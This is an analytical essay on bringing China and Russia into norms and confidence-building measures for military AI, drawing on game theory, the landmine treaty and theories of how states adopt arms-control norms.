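# Bringing China and Russia into norms for military AI: confidence-building measures and the problem of buy-in

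## Military AI, norms and confidence-building measures: the background

Military AI is any military use of artificial intelligence (AI), from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. Governments have argued for more than a decade about weapons that pick their own targets, and since 2023 they have paid growing attention to other military uses of AI. The talks have produced several sets of principles, most of them voluntary. China, Russia and the United States have each refused some of them, and these three countries' armed forces matter most to whether the principles change anything.

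Confidence-building measures are an older and more modest tool, meant to keep rivals from starting a war by accident. They include hotlines, advance notice of missile launches and agreed rules for warships that meet at sea. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) see agreement among experts in industry, universities and government that such measures are an important step for AI, at a time when governments find treaties hard to conclude and keep.

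### What counts as military AI

AI has no settled definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term for any computational technique that lets machines solve complex problems that previously required human thinking, such as interpreting images or producing language. The range of military uses is also broad. When the UN secretary-general asked governments for their views, they listed uses including surveillance, cyber defence, peacekeeping, logistics, training and threat detection.

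This breadth makes it hard to write rules for AI. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington that much later work draws on, compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine and contrasts it with discrete technologies such as missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is harder to inspect because the same model may sort supply orders or rank targets, and owning it reveals little about how a state intends to use it.

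Three kinds of system come up often. The first is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The usual example is the war in Ukraine. Shoker and colleagues refer to reported deployments there and observe that these did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. Such reports are hard to judge because autonomy comes in degrees.

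A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, to a human who decides. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) reports that US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Klare classes Maven as automatic targeting and uses "decision support" only for software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Under the wider definition used here, both kinds of software count as decision support as long as a person makes the decision.

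An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft with no one on board, whether a person pilots it remotely or it steers itself. In early 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a combat vehicle that runs on AI from the company DeepSeek. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the vehicle among China's recent advances. It also quotes a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature such Chinese systems are.

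The categories overlap. A drone that searches for its own targets is both an uncrewed system and an autonomous weapon, while one piloted from the ground is only an uncrewed system. Governments have not agreed on where autonomy begins. India, Japan and Singapore want to limit the term "autonomous weapon" to systems that perform all three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and warn that looser wording would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding "identify" would only narrow the talks. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to each state's interest in how many types of weapon a future rule would cover.

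### Norms, treaty rules and habits

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is law.

A practice becomes a norm when states treat it as an obligation to one another, so that a government that departs from it feels obliged to deny the act or make excuses. When CNAS published its report in 2021, the bombers and submarines that carried nuclear weapons all had people on board. That was a regular practice, but no agreement required it, and Russian military officials had already floated the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. If Russia had built one, other governments would have been alarmed, but they would have struggled to name an obligation it had broken.

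A treaty rule has a text and a date, binds the states that have joined, and usually comes with a procedure for leaving. A norm needs none of these and can apply to states that never signed anything. A written rule can also exist without a norm behind it if nobody expects states to comply.

Norms and confidence-building measures often go together, as on the disputed border between India and China. The two countries agreed in 1996 and 2005 on how their forces should behave there. The agreements did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally fought without firearms, as the agreements provided, and CNAS thinks that norms about legitimate military activity probably kept the death toll down.

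One government's statement of principles is not yet a norm, because other governments don't have to share it. In early 2020, the US Defense Department adopted the principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CNAS sees some use in such declarations, since officials can cite them in arguments inside their own bureaucracy and other governments may take them as a sign of seriousness. But a state that declares principles for ethical AI and then violates them loses credibility, and may weaken the norm for everyone else.

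### Confidence-building measures and arms control

CNAS defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict. CBMs mostly work through transparency, notification and monitoring. They aim to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because of accident or misreading rather than a government's choice.

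Unlike CBMs, arms control consists of agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A cap on the number of armed drones would be arms control, while a promise to warn a neighbour before flying drones near its coast would be a CBM, since it would not limit how many drones either side owns.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are easier to start because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, they require little trust at the outset, generally lack legal force, need no approval from Congress in the American case, and can be revoked by a state to protest a rival's conduct. But that freedom to revoke them also means that a government may abandon a measure during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

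The line between CBMs and arms control is less clear than the definitions suggest. CNAS lists an agreement to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed bombers and submarines as a possible CBM, although a promise not to field a certain kind of weapon looks like arms control by CNAS's own definition. The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) cites the security scholar Marie-France Desjardins as a severe critic of such broad definitions. Her book *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1997) warned that diplomats had oversold CBMs, which take the same painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between hostile states and can fail in the same ways. The term is more useful in its narrow sense, a measure that lowers the risk of unintended war without limiting arsenals.

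The idea of confidence-building measures grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline between their leaders, and an agreement on incidents at sea followed in 1972. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe made confidence-building a formal concept in Helsinki in 1975. The main worry in Europe was that one side might misread the other's large military exercises. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little sign that the measures persuaded anyone of the other side's good intentions.

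The bargain between the two superpowers was limited. Neither ruled out war with the other, but both wanted to avoid starting one by mistake, and they could work together on that while remaining enemies.

Desjardins sorted CBMs into four kinds, and CNAS adapts the list for AI.

Information-sharing and communication measures are the simplest. They include the hotline and the notices of missile launches that American and Russian risk reduction centres exchange. This exchange dates from the Cold War, and Russia kept it up after invading Ukraine. With advance notice, the other side can recognise a missile on its radar as an announced launch.

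Inspection and observer measures let a state check other states' military activities for itself. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory to photograph it. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Some CBMs, like Open Skies, are binding treaties.

"Rules of the road" govern how forces behave when they meet. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by American and Soviet naval ships, gave them ways to signal the presence of submarines, and set up regular consultations. The United States and China have a similar agreement, the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. Their militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review a year of its operation, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

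Limits on military readiness and operations go further than other confidence-building measures because they restrict what forces may do in a given place or at a given time. One example is the restraint on firearms along the Indian-Chinese border. It comes close to arms control because it concerns the use of a weapon, but it did not require either army to give up any firearms.

### Where states discuss military AI

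No single body is in charge of norms for military AI. The five most important forums differ in who belongs and in how easily one state can block the others.

The oldest is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Its expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties gave that group another two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

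The UN General Assembly includes every UN member state and decides by vote, so no country has a veto, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among the five. The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind. Klare reports that the United States did not attend.

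The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society. Each government decides whether to endorse the closing text. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, by the count of Grantland and colleagues. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Spain's official list of endorsers for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 but still includes neither country.

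The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is open to any state that endorses its non-binding measures, and it has no real voting procedure. It had 54 endorsers at their first plenary meeting in March 2024, where they planned three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Its prospects now look poor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* treats the declaration's training and assistance work as over, and Just Security contrasts Washington's former leadership with its present hostility to UN action on military AI.

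The talks between the United States and China exclude Russia, and they make progress only when both governments agree. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), an unusual setting for military questions. American officials announced plans that month for an incident line on AI risk, but the summit that followed in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

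Some diplomats would like to merge the separate initiatives. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that the UN exchanges could grow into one permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make that difficult.

A large majority of states can already pass resolutions and endorse declarations on military AI without waiting for China and Russia, so the first question is what the rules lose when rivals such as these stay outside. The second question is how a state comes to own a norm, or buy in to it. Buy-in means that a state treats the norm as its own, helps to write it, builds it into military doctrine and keeps to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Signing a norm is weak evidence of buy-in. The third question is which confidence-building measures, if any, could lead China and Russia to buy in, and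 whether the United States would meet the same standard.

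## Why rules on military AI need China and Russia

A state that limits its own military AI while its rivals do not may put itself at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense (2017) described the worry that a military fielding only predictable AI, and requiring human approval before it fires, might face an enemy that does neither. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted by CNAS).

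The question is hard because the machines Work describes may make worse decisions than the people they replace. A government might trust its officers' judgement more than software's and still hand decisions to machines, because an enemy that acts first may win before those officers can use their judgement. CNAS thinks decision-support systems could create the same pressure, since a commander who stops to question a recommended target is slower than one who approves it at once.

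At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not. He told Reuters that Russia and China were moving very fast, which he thought made both developing AI and working on its responsible use more urgent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking a rule whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. If military AI fits this description, promises and goodwill will not be enough.

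### The pressure to shorten testing

Test and evaluation, which checks that a system works safely and as intended, is an easy restraint to give up because it takes time that a rival may use to get ahead. CNAS fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country fields poorly tested systems because it expects the others to do so first. The pressure is greatest just before and during wars, and may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. But haste can also be a mistake. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until the war was over.

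American policy now openly favours speed. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

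All this gives Chinese and Russian planners a reason to expect an unsafe American system, though it doesn't prove that the United States has fielded one. Such expectations drive the race that CNAS fears. In 2021 CNAS thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, because military spending on AI was modest and adoption looked routine. That judgement is now outdated, at least as a description of Washington's view, since Hegseth's memorandum calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future.

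There is some experimental evidence that people cut corners when a competitor does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a development race in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

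In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were falling behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were individuals in a short game, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas a badly tested weapon also endangers the other side.

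### Accidents between careful and careless states

A state cannot protect itself just by being careful, because its forces will still meet a rival's machines. CNAS lists the South China Sea, the Black Sea, Syria, and India's borders with China and Pakistan as places where rival militaries already run into each other. China or Russia is a party in most of them. A human crew can follow an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when that no longer suits the situation.

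Two machines that each work as designed may still interact in harmful ways that neither designer foresaw, as fairly simple trading algorithms have done in financial markets. If a vessel loses its radio link, its owners can't call it back, and it may go on fighting after the politicians have agreed to stop. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace treaty ending the War of 1812 had not yet reached them.

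CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) discusses what should happen when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with another country's. The second government has to guess what the collision meant, and if it takes it for a deliberate signal, it may retaliate for an order that nobody gave. Governments have always had to allow for human forces exceeding their orders, but with an autonomous vessel they also have to consider whether any person intended what it did.

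No state can set the rule for such an encounter alone. One navy can program its vessels to turn away at a certain distance, but this helps little if the other navy doesn't know the rule, and it may do harm if the other navy uses the rule to force the vessels off course.

### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows when trust between rivals can solve the testing problem. Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each about to field an autonomous system, and each can either test it fully or field it early.

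If both states test, each scores 0. Each early fielding adds a chance p of an accidental clash, in which each side would lose L. With p at 2% and L at 100, each early fielding lowers both sides' expected scores by pL = 2, whoever did the fielding. A state that fields early alone also gains an advantage g, while the state left behind also loses d = 3. If both field early, neither is ahead and each bears the risk from both systems, so each scores −2 − 2 = −4.

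| State A | State B | A's score if g = 1 | A's score if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | Tests fully | 0 | 0 |
| Fields early | Tests fully | −1 | +1 |
| Tests fully | Fields early | −5 | −5 |
| Fields early | Fields early | −4 | −4 |

With the smaller gain, g = 1, A prefers to test if B tests, since 0 is better than −1, and to field early if B does, since −4 is better than −5. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to test. If A puts that probability at q, testing is worth −5(1 − q) to A on average and fielding early is worth −q − 4(1 − q), so A prefers to test when q is above one half. A drop in A's estimate from 60% to 40% would switch it from testing to fielding early, even if the weapons and what each side wants stayed the same.

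Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Jervis (1978) used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that want the same thing may fail to get it. Confidence-building measures, such as officers explaining their test procedures to one another or warning of a deployment, may raise A's estimate from 40% to 60%, which is enough for A to cooperate.

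With g = 3, A does better by fielding early whatever B does. If B tests, A gets +1 instead of 0, and if B rushes, A gets −4 instead of −5. B reasons the same way, so both end at −4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will test gets its best result by rushing. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once g, the gain from going first, exceeds 2, the risk a state brings on itself by fielding early.

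When g is above 2, both states will test only if something changes the scores. Limits with penalties could shrink the gain from fielding early. Repetition can also help, as Jervis points out. If the states face the same choice repeatedly, and B responds to one early fielding by rushing in every later round, A gains 1 once and then scores −4 in each round after that. With these numbers, A keeps testing as long as it values each round at more than a fifth of the one before it. But B can respond only if it can detect early fielding, so this depends on verification.

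Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives such situations more than anything else. In the example, d represents that fear. If d drops below 2 while g stays at 1, A tests even when it expects B to rush. Strong states can be more patient than weak ones, provided they feel strong. Jervis cites the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The programme's opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

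Measures that make encounters safer can also encourage states to rush. Suppose agreed rules at sea cut the added chance of a clash from 2% to 0.5%. Two states that both rush now end at −1 instead of −4, a large improvement whatever the value of g. But rushing alone also becomes less risky. With g = 1 it now yields +0.5, so states that would have trusted each other and tested may both field early. Rules for encounters limit the damage from poor testing, but states still need to test.

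Scholars disagree about which game best describes the AI race between governments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient", so a state that slows down alone always loses ground. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). They think such a race is so likely to bring war or loss of control that each side would rather stop if the other did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the type of game depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled system would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

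Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the prospect of catastrophe, so it does not carry over to software that sorts supply orders or ranks targets. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing language models, draws a distinction that is more useful for military AI, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A system that fails in the field gives its owner little advantage, so a state may often gain little by skipping tests. It would gain more from a reliable weapon that an agreement would forbid.

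Planners can also put themselves in a prisoner's dilemma by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

### Which rules depend most on rivals

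Rules for encounters between militaries work only if rivals accept them, because they are meant to prevent clashes between forces that might fight each other. The states that endorsed the A Coruña text, including Canada, Germany, Britain and South Korea, are in little danger of clashing with each other. An agreement among them about how drone ships should pass would do almost nothing for safety in the South China Sea.

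Limits on military AI capability depend largely on China and Russia. Without them, a ban on a type of autonomous weapon may still spare people whom its members would have attacked with it, and may slow trade in the weapon. But members would give up military strength while rivals outside the ban kept theirs. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, doubts that a complete ban is achievable. In remarks from an unofficial US-China dialogue, reported in Gardels's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, she calls the militarisation of AI all but inevitable and prefers to hold AI weapons to existing international law.

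Humanitarian duties depend least on what rivals do. The laws of war oblige an army to spare civilians whatever its enemy does, and an army that checks its targeting software for errors protects civilians even if its opponent does not. Such duties can still slow an army in battle, so Work's question still partly applies to them.

### Starting with the willing

Many diplomats would prefer not to wait for China and Russia. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made this case for the Council on Foreign Relations after the A Coruña summit. They note that middle powers created the REAIM process and have always led it, and urge them to continue it however much the United States and China take part. The summits could help smaller militaries learn to use AI safely and could take over training work from the American-led Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn admit that this makes a broad consensus less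 likely, but they think it would be worse to scale back and wait for Washington to decide its policy, because armies are meanwhile fielding AI with inconsistent policies or none.

This argument is persuasive for shared training and humanitarian duties, but the willing states may not keep up their efforts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, casts doubt on whether there will be a fourth summit. It also reports that the third summit's text left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission.

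Supporters of this approach can point to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. In the mid-1990s, talks on mines had stalled under the consensus rule of the CCW. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed that rule in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries did. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Even so, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

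The ban also seemed to influence states outside it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new mines of this kind, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied them to nobody until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint. The shipment to Ukraine broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports (Landmine Monitor, 2025), which began about five years before the treaty.

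Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a large scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all on or near Russia's border, have left the treaty. Ukraine is still a member but has declared its obligations suspended, which the treaty does not allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports evidence that Ukraine has used mines too. In December 2025 Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines. The treaty still binds 162 states.

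The treaty has therefore lasted best among states that had little to fear from a neighbour outside it. A government that destroys its mines and clears its fields makes its own farmers safer whatever Russia does, so most of the benefit never depended on rivals. For Russia's neighbours, the invasion increased the disadvantage of being the side without the weapon (d in the worked example), and they left. Military AI puts states in a position more like that of Russia's neighbours than that of the members who stayed, because the leading powers expect it to matter across all of warfare and software is harder to inspect than mines. A treaty among willing states might still shame outsiders into some restraint, but it would be under the most strain on the borders where an accident is most likely.

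### What talks might give away

Some critics accept that the rules need rivals but think it unwise to negotiate with them, partly for fear of exposing secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state complies may also reveal enough to weaken it. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument and expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. The objection is strong against limits on capability but much weaker against rules for encounters, since each side can watch how the other's ships behave without seeing any code.

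A rival might also use talks to delay. That does little harm if both sides keep building as before, which confidence-building measures allow. Delay is more dangerous for a willing majority that holds back its own agreement until the last objector accepts it, as the mine campaigners understood. CNAS also warns that quarrels over the details of a broad code can lead countries to start rival forums, as has happened with rules for cyberspace. Middle powers can avoid both problems by agreeing now on what they can do alone while the nuclear powers negotiate about encounters. Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, a commentary by three CNAS researchers, similarly recommends that Washington build standards with allies and also talk to Beijing about shared dangers, because accidents with military AI serve no one.

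Others fear that talks reward bad behaviour, or bind only the honest side. CNAS replied in a 2026 commentary that a channel to Beijing can carry firm warnings as well as concessions, and that China will look obstructive if it walks out. This is rather hopeful, since a government can attend talks for appearances and change nothing. The worry about one-sided compliance is stronger. CNAS concedes in the same commentary that China complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, and it argued in 2021 that democracies tend to comply more because their bureaucracies enforce what they sign. Cheating could badly hurt a state that has cut its weapons in reliance on a rival's promise, but a state that has only agreed on how its ships will pass a rival's risks far less. It will also probably discover any cheating the first time their ships meet.

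China and Russia have grounds for the same suspicion of the United States, which did not endorse the A Coruña text, voted against the UN resolution on military AI and has told its own forces to remove testing as an obstacle. If rules for encounters must include every state whose forces might collide, they must include the United States on the same terms as China and Russia.

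## How states come to own an arms-control norm

Rules for encounters between rival forces can benefit both sides, but a government may refuse them because a rival wrote them, or sign them and never train its crews to follow them. Political scientists disagree about how states come to treat a rule as their own, mainly about whether governments are convinced by it, care about their reputation, or simply find it convenient.

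### The life cycle of a norm

The best-known account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It divides a norm's life into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argues that states have different motives at each stage.

A norm emerges when campaigners, known as norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war, and that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Campaigners need an organisation to work from, and they usually also need governments to write the norm into international rules, which make clear what counts as a violation.

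Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, even without domestic campaigns for it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, but some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest two conditions for a norm's tipping point. It rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and these must include some "critical states", those whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the campaign against them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped to set off the rush to sign that December. The United States, also a critical state, refused to join, so a norm can reach its tipping point without the support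 of every critical state.

During a cascade, governments join because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to be well thought of. Legitimacy abroad also matters at home, since citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries think of them. In the last stage, officials follow the norm without debating it. Professional training and habit help bring this about. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that confidence-building measures and Track II dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts, may work in this slow way. People who solve technical problems together come to trust one another, and their views may converge even though nobody set out to change them.

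By these criteria, norms on military AI are at an early stage. Neither the A Coruña text nor the Political Declaration, as of its first plenary, had endorsements from a third of the UN's 193 members, or about 64 states. Far more states voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, but voting for a non-binding resolution falls far short of adopting a norm. The second condition is harder to meet, because China, Russia and the United States are all critical to any rule about encounters between their forces. A cascade among other states might put pressure on them, but such a rule would still need their agreement.

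The one-third threshold is also only a pattern observed in past campaigns. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms reach a tipping point or can predict when they will, and many norms never reach one.

### Recasting a foreign rule

In the norm life cycle, norms spread from campaigners to governments, which accept or resist them. Amitav Acharya argues in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that this underrates the role of the recipients. He draws on historians of Southeast Asia who found that local rulers sought out Indian ideas about kingship because these strengthened their authority. The rulers adopted what suited them and kept their older beliefs.

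In what Acharya calls localisation, local actors recast a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs and practices, "grafting" it onto a rule they already have and "pruning" the parts that clash. Localisation is most likely when people still respect their existing institutions but find them inadequate to a new problem. The norm also needs credible local advocates who are not seen as stooges of outsiders, and something in local tradition to attach it to. It helps if borrowing the norm brings the local tradition wider recognition.

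He tests the idea on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One drew on "common security", a Cold War European idea that rivals are safer reassuring each other than arming against each other. Asian advocates reframed it as "cooperative security", and ASEAN, which already worked by informal consultation, became the centre of a new security forum for the Asia-Pacific. The other proposal, "flexible engagement", would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. That rule was central to the group's identity, and the proposal produced only weak policy instruments.

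Acharya takes a Soviet example, closer to the present problem, from the scholar Geoffrey Wiseman. Some Soviet defence experts wanted to adopt "non-provocative defence", which means building forces that can defend but not easily attack. They revived a defensive tradition from Soviet military history so that critics could not accuse them of borrowing from the West. Supporters of human control over weapons might do something similar in China. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, so a PLA officer could defend human control as a way of keeping weapons under the Party's command, without citing any Dutch or American text.

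States can also create local rules to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by stronger states. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) calls this "subsidiarity" and describes how Third World leaders resisted Cold War alliances, especially the US-led Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The concept helps explain why a government might reject an American-led text and still want rules. It fits China and Russia awkwardly, though, because many of their neighbours want protection from them.

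### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

In *Social States* (2008), a study of China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, Alastair Iain Johnston looks more closely at the diplomats who attend the meetings. He distinguishes three ways in which taking part might change a state's behaviour without bribes or threats.

A newcomer mimics when it copies what others do to cope with an unfamiliar setting. China had few arms-control specialists when it joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980. Its diplomats learned the conference's routines, such as submitting working papers, and Beijing gradually set up offices to handle the talks. Copying commits a government to very little, but it produces officials whose job is arms control.

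Under social influence, a government conforms to a rule to win status or avoid shame, without changing its opinion of the rule. This works only if the praise or criticism comes from an audience whose opinion the government values. Complaints from Washington may matter less to Beijing or Moscow than complaints from developing countries whose support they seek.

Persuasion has the deepest effect because it changes officials' minds about what makes their country safe. Johnston's chapter *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003) uses social psychology to predict when this will happen. People are easier to persuade when they have few settled views on the subject, when the argument comes from a respected member of a small group they belong to, and when their superiors leave them some freedom. Persuasion should therefore work better in a small forum that discusses problems and decides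 by consensus than in a large one that votes, though consensus also gives every member a veto.

The effects of influence and persuasion last under different conditions. A state that complies to protect its image has less reason to comply when nobody is watching or when it stops caring what others think. Officials who have been persuaded have a reason to keep the rule even in secret, but the state may stop complying if their superiors replace them.

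### China's record in the 1980s and 1990s

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is Johnston's best case for social influence. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would leave China with far less data for designing new warheads. Its negotiators sought an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which they later dropped, and tight limits on inspections, on which they compromised. China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. Johnston argues that Chinese leaders did not want to damage their image as a responsible major power by opposing a treaty that most of the world supported, and that no reward or threat explains China's decision.

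Self-interest explains the timing of China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty well. China completed a final series of tests before it stopped testing, so it may already have had the designs it needed. The treaty also restrained the United States, and it put pressure on India, which had not yet declared itself a nuclear power. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Self-interest explains less well why a state with a small arsenal accepted a lasting disadvantage against two states with much larger arsenals.

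Johnston also sees social influence in China's acceptance of the CCW's amended landmine protocol of 1996. The protocol requires that ordinary metal detectors can find anti-personnel mines, and that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy or disable themselves. China had large stocks of mines with very little metal in them and had to modify or give up some of these, even though mines were a cheap weapon that its army valued for defending long borders. It ratified the protocol in 1998. In Johnston's view, the growing stigma attached to mines made refusal embarrassing.

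Self-interest explains this case at least as well. The protocol let states delay meeting its main technical requirements for nine years, as China did, and it let them keep using mines. By accepting modest limits, China could also deflect pressure to join the complete ban, and it has never joined.

Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, the security forum that grew out of the "cooperative security" proposal. It began meeting in 1994 and works by consensus, without binding decisions. China joined warily, fearing that the United States would dominate the forum or that its neighbours would combine against it. By 1997 China was co-chairing a forum meeting on confidence-building measures in Beijing, and its officials were speaking of mutual security. China gave up little in material terms, but it accepted that its neighbours could discuss security as a group, rather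 than one at a time with China, as it had preferred. It also became somewhat more open about its defence policy.

In his 2003 chapter, Johnston reasons that if persuasion was at work, China's arguments for taking part should have moved closer to the forum's own ideas, the officials most exposed to it should have become its strongest supporters, and nobody should have been offering China rewards or threatening it. If China was only pursuing power, its suspicions should not have changed, and all the relevant officials should have treated the forum as a tool against the United States. A third possibility is that China relaxed only because it learned that it would give up almost nothing by taking part. Johnston concludes that some persuasion took place, mainly among the diplomats who handled the forum. One senior Chinese analyst told him that before joining, China had not known what its interests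 were on matters such as transparency and military observers, because it had never had to study them.

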